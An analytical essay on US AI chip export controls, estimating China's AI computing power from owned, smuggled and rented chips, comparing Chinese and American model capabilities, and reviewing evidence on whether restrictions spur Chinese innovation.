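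Chinese-designed chips add about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 of these, and chips from nine smaller designers, including units of Alibaba and Baidu, make up the rest. Zakaria converted the chips at their advertised speeds, but it is unclear whether they reach those speeds in use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) similarly estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had been falling. Epoch counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Without the nine smaller designers, Zakaria's total for legal and Chinese-made chips would be about 1.16 million, close to Epoch's count. But the two counts are not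 independent, because Zakaria took many of the chip numbers from Epoch.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of it.

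Epoch estimated how many chips have been smuggled into China by looking separately at diversions from legitimate supply chains and at sales to buyers in China. For the supply estimate, it added up allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and reporters have questioned where tens of thousands of chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, have gone.

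Epoch then lowered the figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. Epoch assumed that reporters and investigators had detected about 25% of the trade, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. If the confirmed cases came to 200,000 chips, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch drew partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

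Epoch made its estimate from the buyers' end by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, but the number of chips per seller is much less certain, and Epoch's range is about 200 to 12,000 a year. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the supply end and 700,000 from the buyers' end.

Epoch combined the two results into an estimate with a narrower range than either. That is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but some of the same cases appear in both. Other researchers' estimates don't offer much of a check either. CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, Zakaria built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch based its buyer-side estimate on the CNAS method, so all three could share a mistake. A single piece of news can also change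 these estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

Customs records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. A server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's records and an import in China's, and mirror-trade analysis compares the two. For 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch describes this pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

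A gap like this can have innocent causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually do not. Officials in the two countries may classify the same machine differently, or credit it to different countries if it passes through a third port. Freight cannot explain a sixfold difference, but classification might explain part of it. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch probably already counted these chips, so they should not be added to its 660,000. They make the bottom of Epoch's range more plausible, because the $3.2 billion covers only one route over two years.

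Smuggling may also explain why Epoch finds that Chinese owners hold about 5% of the world's computing power while about 10% is located in China. The median smuggling estimate is roughly 3% of the world total, and the smaller Chinese designers supply another 1%. Together these would cover most of the gap. The two figures come from different methods and dates, so the match is only suggestive.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

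Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's newest chips could legally rent them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent got access to 15,000 B200 chips, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud provider. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the deal covers about 38,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the capacity in new Southeast Asian data centres under five- to seven-year contracts.

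Estimates of how much US computing power China rents through the cloud vary more than estimates for any other source. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and removed those that went to China or to companies that do not rent out computing power, which left 16 million. King then subtracted what the leading American AI developers use, which left 11 million, and sorted through Nvidia's smaller customers, which reduced the total to 9 million.

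Those 9 million are all the chips available to rent. China could be using them all only if no other customer rented any, so 9 million is an upper limit, not a plausible estimate. King thinks the real number is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate. Unreported deals would raise it, and deals for data centres still under construction would lower it. Zakaria ran a simulation based on known projects, with an allowance for undiscovered ones, and got about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

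Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Zakaria doubts that rented chips can be used this way, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside a data centre, so their distance from China matters little.

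The cloud companies could resolve most of this uncertainty, but they do not publish the figures. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none gave an answer. King knows of no provider that reports the number to the US government.

### Megaspeed

Even a very large buyer can be hard to trace, as the Megaspeed case shows. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, put the company's imports at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and found that its ultimate owners are hard to identify and may have ties to China.

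Epoch AI, drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, estimates that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 are mostly newer models and would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the computing power that Chinese companies own by Epoch's count. They may be in China, in storage, or in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

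Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism because his department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The chips that Nvidia did find may also matter, because McGuire said in an interview in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule could let it pursue Megaspeed for renting computing power to Chinese companies. A chip from Megaspeed could therefore belong in the total for smuggling, the total for renting, or neither. Unless officials have a secret estimate much better than the public ones, they could not have known how much computing power China had when they set the 2025 and 2026 limits.

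### Adding up the four sources

Epoch's ownership figure covers both legal imports and Huawei's chips, so the sum has three parts. The numbers are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the central figure for renting comes from Zakaria.

| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Rented | 0.67 | 1.03 | 9.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.7 | 11.6 |

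The range from 2 million to 11.6 million is much wider than the evidence justifies. The top figure is right only if smuggling and renting are both at their highest estimates. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper figure, the chance that both do is 1 in 400. The 9 million figure is a ceiling, so the chance here is far smaller. The errors may also offset each other, because a Chinese company that cannot find smuggled chips has more reason to rent, and a Megaspeed chip that was not smuggled may have been rented.

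Zakaria's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a stated 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Adding the low ends of the four separate ranges gives the bottom figure, and adding the high ends gives the top one. If the errors in the four estimates are unrelated, a rough calculation gives a 90% range closer to 2.2 million to 4 million. The top of that range is still nearly twice the bottom, but an official could work with it. The range would widen again if all four estimates shared a mistake, such as a wrong figure for Nvidia's sales.

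ChinaTalk also tried to check the total from the demand side, in the second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino. Corvino estimated that running China's AI services takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents at any moment. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this implies about 431,000 installed, and training adds another 128,000. Corvino assumed that 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, and dividing the sum by that share gave 2.8 million. The two researchers did not compare results until both had finished.

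The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on assuming that 20% of chips are busy. If the share is 10%, the estimate is 5.6 million, and if it is 30%, the estimate is 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 chips already include those waiting for work. Starting from the chips that are actually running, about 271,000 with training averaged over the year, the same 20% gives only about 1.4 million.

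### What unrestricted sales would add in 2026

Estimates of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress therefore looked only at chips made in 2026, first for the proposed B30A and then for the H200.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) measures computing power in B300s, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. American firms were expected to make chips with the combined computing power of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and Chinese firms 167,000. The paper assumes that American buyers get three quarters of the American-made chips that do not go to China. If none go to China, the United States gains the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, 31 times as much new computing power as China.

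If smugglers bring in 4% of American output, as the institute estimates they did in 2024, China gains another 276,000 and the ratio falls to 11.7. Legal sales lower it further, by an amount that depends on how much China buys and on whether supply is elastic, meaning that factories can make extra chips to meet the orders. If supply is fixed, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

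| What China obtains | China's total (millions of B300s) | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own chips | 0.17 | 31 | 31 |
| Own and smuggled chips | 0.44 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.30 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.12 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all American output | 3.27 | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

A ratio exaggerates small changes when China starts with very little computing power. Smuggling 276,000 chips takes 19 points off the American lead, but then selling China three times that number takes off only about 8 more. An official who judged policies by the ratio alone would rate the smuggling as worse than the much larger sale.

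The demand figures are educated guesses. The institute chose 26% because China provided that share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. It based the 45% figure on chipmaking equipment, because several foreign suppliers got well over 40% of their revenue from China during its 2024 stockpiling. The bottom row also assumes that companies such as Google and Amazon would sell China the chips they now keep for their own clouds, which the institute calls an extreme case. Beijing could also hold demand far below 26% by telling companies not to buy, as it did with the H20, although the institute expected such bans to be short-lived or limited.

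For the H200, the Institute for Progress changed several of these assumptions. H200s cost about 50% more than B300s for the same computing power, so the same Chinese spending buys only about 70% as much. The institute capped Beijing's subsidy at $15 billion, lower than in most of the B30A cases, because Beijing has less reason to subsidise older chips. It also assumed that smuggling of Blackwell chips would continue, since H200 sales would not satisfy buyers who wanted the newest model.

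The largest change was to separate 4-bit from 8-bit arithmetic. A chip can do more calculations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits, but the results are somewhat less accurate. A B300 does about 5,000 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. An H200 does about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers and, like Huawei's chips, has no 4-bit mode. If American companies use only 8-bit arithmetic, the lead with no exports or smuggling is 21 times. If they use 4-bit arithmetic wherever their chips allow it, about 70% of American output triples, which multiplies the total by about 2.4 and raises the lead to 49 times.

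Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the lead to between 4.0 and 1.3 times with 8-bit arithmetic, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times with 4-bit. These figures come from the body of the institute's report, which separates the two kinds of arithmetic. Its summary combines them into a single range of 6.7 to 1.2 times, with a slightly lower bottom figure. In December 2025, the institute knew of no leading company that was training models in a way that exploited the 4-bit speed, so the 8-bit figures were more accurate at the time. For running models, the difference matters less than it seems. An H200 can store a model's parameters as 4-bit numbers and calculate with them in 8-bit, which captures much of the benefit of 4-bit because memory is usually the bottleneck.

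Supply in 2026 has looked more fixed than elastic. The H200 and Blackwell chips use the same type of HBM, which is scarce worldwide, and compete for the same packaging capacity. Making H200s instead of Blackwells also gives up more computing power than it adds, because a wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories make chips, yields more computing power as Blackwells. BIS requires exporters to promise that sales to China take nothing from American customers. If they could keep that promise, the elastic column would apply.

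The estimates also differ because they use different units. The institute calculates H100-equivalents from TPP, the measure in BIS's rules, which gives a chip full credit for 4-bit speed and makes one B300 worth about 3.8 H100s. Epoch and ChinaTalk count 8-bit calculations, which makes a B300 worth about 2.5. American output for 2026 is therefore 26 million H100-equivalents by the institute's count and roughly 17 million by Epoch's. Dividing a Chinese total from one source by an American total from the other gives a ratio that is off by about half, on top of any uncertainty in the estimates themselves.

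BIS capped H200 sales to China, but CNAS still expected almost 900,000 of the chips under the cap. They would provide nearly as much computing power as Chinese companies owned in total at the end of 2025.

### From the totals to the effect of the limit

The B30A scenarios roughly estimate how much computing power a ban on that chip takes away from China. If China would have bought 26% of Nvidia's planned output, it would have obtained 1.13 million B300s. Under a ban it still gets 276,000 by smuggling, so the ban removes about 850,000. The ban removes about 1.7 million if China would have bought 45%, and about 2.8 million in the extreme case. These estimates differ by a factor of more than three only because they use different guesses about Chinese demand.

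In the 26% case, where legal chips replace the smuggled ones, these figures also imply a displacement, d, of about 0.24. The Institute for Progress assumed that sales replace no Chinese chips, because it believed Chinese factories cannot meet demand. This assumption is disputed, but even if sales replaced China's entire expected output, equivalent to 167,000 B300s, d would rise only to 0.39. Critics who think displacement in 2026 is much higher than that have to show that Chinese output is larger than the institute believes.

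Renting could raise d much more, and the institute did not add rented chips to China's total. Zakaria's estimate of about 1 million rented H100-equivalents equals about 400,000 B300s. If Chinese companies gave up all of that rented computing power when they could buy their own chips, d would be about 0.75. They would probably keep some of it, because many have signed long contracts and could use both rented and purchased chips, but renting is still the source that matters most for the effect of a ban. Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's figure for this share is already two fifths.

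The November 2026 rule on remote access should make a limit on direct sales more effective, because a company that cannot buy a chip will find it harder to rent one. McGuire welcomed the rule but told ChinaTalk that it has a large gap, because it does not apply to data centres inside the United States. McGuire expects Chinese customers to move their computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia until BIS closes the gap. If they do, refusing a Chinese company an H200 may still reduce its computing power by much less than one H200 provides.

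## Estimate what less computing power does to AI capability

Even if officials knew exactly how much computing power a limit had taken from China, they would still have to estimate how much that had weakened Chinese AI. Capability does not fall in proportion to computing power. China has roughly a seventh as much computing power as the United States, yet its best models have usually trailed the best American ones by less than a year.

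### Training, experiments and users

AI companies divide their computing power between training models, running research experiments and serving users. Training begins with pretraining, which builds a model's general abilities from an enormous body of text, followed by post-training, which improves its performance on particular tasks. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power will fall from 67% in early 2024 to about 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share will rise from 5% to 55%. Much of post-training consists of running the model many times and grading its answers, which depends more on fast memory than on fast links between chips. The 2022 limit on link speed therefore targeted pretraining, which now takes up a small share of the leading companies'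 computing power.

Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers try out ideas, most of which fail. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, compares this work to a chemist trying many mixtures before settling on a formula. Qian reports that a shortage of computing power gives researchers at Chinese companies less freedom to test new ideas, which makes it harder for those companies to recruit people working in the United States.

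Computing power also affects how capable a model is when customers use it. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. They generally do better with more steps, but each step uses computing power, so a company short of chips may have to offer its customers a weaker version of its model.

A company that loses computing power can choose which use to cut. Suppose it has 100 units, uses 30 for training, 30 for experiments and 40 to serve users, and then loses 30. It can protect the training run by cutting experiments and service by 15 units each. Its next model comes out on time and scores as well as planned. Customers notice slower service or higher prices, and a year or two later the company lacks whatever methods it would have found through the cancelled experiments.

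Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, would miss nearly all of this because they test finished models on chips the tester supplies. When the US government tested a DeepSeek model in April 2026, it ran the model in the cloud on H200s and B200s, which Chinese companies cannot freely buy. Developers that publish their models' weights can also leave serving foreign users to foreign companies that have their own chips.

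### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023, American models have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months up to December 2025, with an average of seven months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, published the most carefully documented estimate in May 2026. CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

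p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

which equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and rescaled them so that 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

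In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched American models that were only two months old, while CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. The estimates differ because they use different benchmarks. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests and science questions, but it solved 44% of a test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 32% of hacking challenges, compared with 71%. Eight months is the better estimate of general ability, because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and developers could not have trained on the software test, which is not public. Someone who cares only about contest mathematics could reasonably say the gap had almost closed.

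| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, five subject areas | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
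| Barry | October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap between open-weight and closed models is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. But these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

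Some experts saw almost no gap between American and Chinese AI in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Until then, estimates that the US led by six to 12 months had reassured American officials and AI executives, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had "caught up", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By September K3 had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The firm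 had changed its tests in the meantime, which explains some of the drop.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows until the next one. Suppose a new Chinese model comes out every six months and matches the best American model from four months earlier. The lag is four months on release day and ten months just before the next release, for an average of seven. Measuring on release day therefore understates the average lag, in this case by three months.

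By the same arithmetic, a chip shortage could widen the gap without making any single model worse. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months and rents much of its computing power abroad. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if the remote access rule cuts off that rented computing power entirely, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A 12-month interval would raise the average lag in the example from seven months to ten, though releases by other Chinese companies would offset part of that increase.

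Chips are only one cause of the delays. Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and American companies have become better at blocking it. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but these safeguards have helped delay it, and the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

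Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation delays updates to existing models by hurting post-training, while limits on rented computing power hurt the pretraining of new flagships. If Chan is right, analysts could partly separate the effects of the two restrictions by comparing delays to updates with delays to flagships. But Washington and the AI companies tightened both within a few months, and flagships need post-training too, so blocking distillation could also delay them.

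### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the most common example in arguments about chip controls, and both sides cite it as evidence. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained V3, a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model priced at about 4% of OpenAI's equivalent. Technology shares fell sharply, and many commentators concluded that China no longer needed the best American chips.

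The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries or the cost of buying the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that run took 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for 58 days. DeepSeek priced each hour at about $2, roughly the cost of renting the chip. DeepSeek had also acquired a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, and RAND thinks this cluster may have made its efficiency gains possible.

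Critics of the controls see DeepSeek's V3 as proof that clever engineering can replace the chips the US withholds. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) make a milder claim in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, that the DeepSeek models illustrate both the pressure of the controls and China's capacity to innovate under them.

RAND draws the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek's V3 ran on a chip that the first version of the rules had failed to cover, so it is weak evidence of what a working limit would do. RAND also cites complaints by DeepSeek's founder about the chip embargo. American companies can apply DeepSeek's methods to far more chips. RAND adds that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with little computing power would be leading the field.

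RAND also argues that V3 was not very surprising, because better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. As a rough check, Epoch estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many. Halving every eight months over the 21 months between them would also bring the total down to about a sixth. An updated V3 scored about 11 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but not by enough to overturn it.

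According to RAND, DeepSeek would have had more difficulty training V3 if BIS had fixed the rule sooner. It probably could still have done so. If the company had been limited to H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly than H100s, it would have needed about 13,400 of them to finish V3 in the same 58 days, and somewhat more to make up for the difficulty of linking so many chips. Those chips would have been expensive, but they amount to less than 1% of the H20s that Chinese companies later bought. A limit on chip quality can hardly prevent a training run this small. It can reduce how many such runs a company attempts and how many users it can serve, but V3's cost doesn't measure either effect.

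DeepSeek's newer models have not settled the argument. The company previewed V4 in April 2026 and has been moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is much easier than training one on them. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training V5 in 2027. This plan suggests that DeepSeek did much of its earlier training on Nvidia's chips.

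In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, went further, writing on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's barred Blackwell chips. Nikkei Asia reported the post and Singh repeated the claim, but Singh describes no evidence beyond DePue's reference to his own research. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had earlier accused Moonshot of acquiring embargoed Nvidia chips, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026).

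Even if DePue is right, the companies may have broken no rule, since they could rent Blackwells abroad before the November rule. But if the best Chinese models depended on Blackwells, their small benchmark lag behind American models is evidence of how well Chinese companies get around the controls, and almost no evidence of how they would do without the chips. Chan therefore wants to judge the controls by models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects 2027 to show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

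### Converting a shortage into months

The usual way to estimate the effect of a shortage is to ask how long better algorithms would take to make up for it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many benchmarks on one scale and used it to estimate how fast algorithms improve. On their estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a developer has k times less computing power than its rival, the time it needs to reach the rival's present level is

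months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln 6

RAND's slower trend, with the requirement halving every eight months, gives much longer delays.

| Shortfall | Months at sixfold a year | Months at RAND's trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 | 13 |
| 10 times | 15 | 27 |
| 30 times | 23 | 39 |

A sevenfold shortfall, about the size of the national gap, implies a lag of 13 months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one. Both are longer than the seven or eight months that Epoch and CAISI measured. One reason is that the formula should compare the computing power two companies put into their models, and national totals are a poor guide to that. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Distillation may be another reason, though Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, does not think it is the main one.

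A follower with a threefold shortfall in computing power needs seven months to reach the leader's current level, but the leader improves in the meantime. If both use the same methods and the shortfall stays at threefold, the follower remains seven months behind. If instead the leader's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have, and the follower's does not grow, a tenfold shortfall becomes 25-fold after a year, and the delay rises from 15 months to almost 22.

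Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it covers as in the two before, so a lag of the same number of months now means a larger gap in ability. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 9.4 points below the best American model, and OpenAI's o3 had passed its score nearly eight months earlier. Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models for early 2026 found a similar gap of 8 points but a lag of only four months. The models differ, so these two results are only loosely comparable, but the months alone would suggest that the gap had halved.

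If the follower learns of each new method six months late, every delay in the table grows by six months, so a threefold shortfall in computing power means a 13-month delay. Some of the most valuable methods are secret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted the causes of the speed-up, partly because publishing them could give others a "roadmap". DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so American companies can adopt its methods immediately.

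The formula also treats algorithms and computing power as separate, although researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in its forecasts, so slower growth in computing power also slows algorithmic progress. Some methods also help only at scale. Epoch estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, multiplied efficiency by 10 to 50 in large training runs, while some smaller refinements gave no gain in training. If a shortage cut a follower's algorithmic progress from sixfold to threefold a year, and the follower could not use the leader's methods, it would need 25 months instead of 15 to make up a tenfold shortfall in computing power.

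Having too few chips for experiments may matter more than having too few for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it labels speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, took about a sixteenth as many operations and scored five points lower on Epoch's index.

About 19,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in 100 days if they ran at 40% of their top speed. Chinese companies own, smuggle and rent the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, and the chips that Tencent rents through one Japanese provider would be enough for such a run. A limit that leaves China near its present total therefore cannot stop a well-funded Chinese company from completing one. The shortage probably does more damage earlier, by limiting the experiments researchers use to decide which model to train.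 RAND points out that American companies can run far more of these experiments than their competitors.

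## Estimate whether restriction speeds up the target's own innovation

A shortage of computing power also gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. If an export restriction speeds up that work enough, it backfires. Economists have studied how earlier American controls affected Chinese firms' research. Some found that firms did much more research after losing access to American goods, some found no change, and some found a decline.

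Restriction could plausibly speed up or slow down the target's innovation. A firm that can no longer buy an American part has to find or design a substitute, and Chinese suppliers that used to lose orders to American rivals gain customers, whose payments can fund research. But the firm also loses equipment, revenue and American colleagues to learn from. In the past, restrictions have sometimes increased innovation on balance. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that the blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars spurred French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, and that China's cuts to rare earth exports in 2010 spurred innovation in the industries worldwide that depended on them.

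### The 2007 rule

The best evidence of backfire concerns the 2007 rule on goods with military uses. BIS's 2006 draft covered 77 product groups. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 and controlled the other 59, which included semiconductors. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported at least one controlled product before 2007 with firms that had imported dropped products but no controlled ones. Both groups bought specialised goods that had worried American officials, so they should have been more alike than Chinese manufacturers picked at random.

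Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose firms in the first group go from 10 patents a year to 20, while those in the second go from 10 to 15. Something that affected everyone, such as China's general patent boom, explains the 5-patent increase the groups share. The rule explains the first group's other 5, provided both groups' patent counts would have risen by the same amount without it.

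The affected firms' imports of controlled goods fell 89.5% from the United States and 55.4% overall, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. R&D spending rose 49.1%, patent applications 41.3% and the number of active inventors 30.4%. Patents related to the controlled products rose 65.1% and unrelated ones 41.6%, which suggests that firms did more than copy what they had lost. The increase in patenting lasted at least six years. Even so, the firms shrank relative to the comparison group, with sales falling 3.4% and capital 5.7%.

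Liu and colleagues also found that related patents rose 361% among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods. The percentage is large because these suppliers had hardly any such patents before the rule. Filings rose by 0.07 patents per firm a year, from a base of about 0.02. At those rates, fifty suppliers together would have filed about one related patent a year before the rule and four or five a year afterwards.

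The supplier result also rests on incomplete data. The tax invoices that show which firms sell to which begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues assumed the same links held in earlier years. A firm that invented a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would therefore look like a long-standing supplier, while a firm that tried and failed might not appear at all, which would tend to exaggerate the effect.

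The results for buyers are more reliable, though less so for R&D. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, growth and past research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The 18 dropped products were not a random sample, because BIS chose what to control mainly by military usefulness. If Beijing was also putting more money into military technology in those years, buyers of the controlled goods might have increased their research without any American rule. Liu and colleagues adjusted for state ownership and tariffs, which would remove only part of this problem.

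### Firms on the Entity List

Most newer studies look at Chinese firms that BIS has blacklisted by adding them to its Entity List. The list had about 1,100 Chinese entries by January 2026, most added after 2018.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, matched blacklisted Chinese firms with others in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Blacklisting reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when the researchers weighted patents by how often later patents cited them. The decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and those firms then worked with Americans less. Firms without American partners did not file fewer patents and may have filed more. Applications fell less at firms that already had many patents.

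Cao and colleagues also used patent citations to trace how the effect spread to other fields. Chinese firms in fields that build on the blacklisted firms' technology patented less. Firms in the fields that the blacklisted firms draw on patented slightly more, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that suppliers responded to the 2007 rule.

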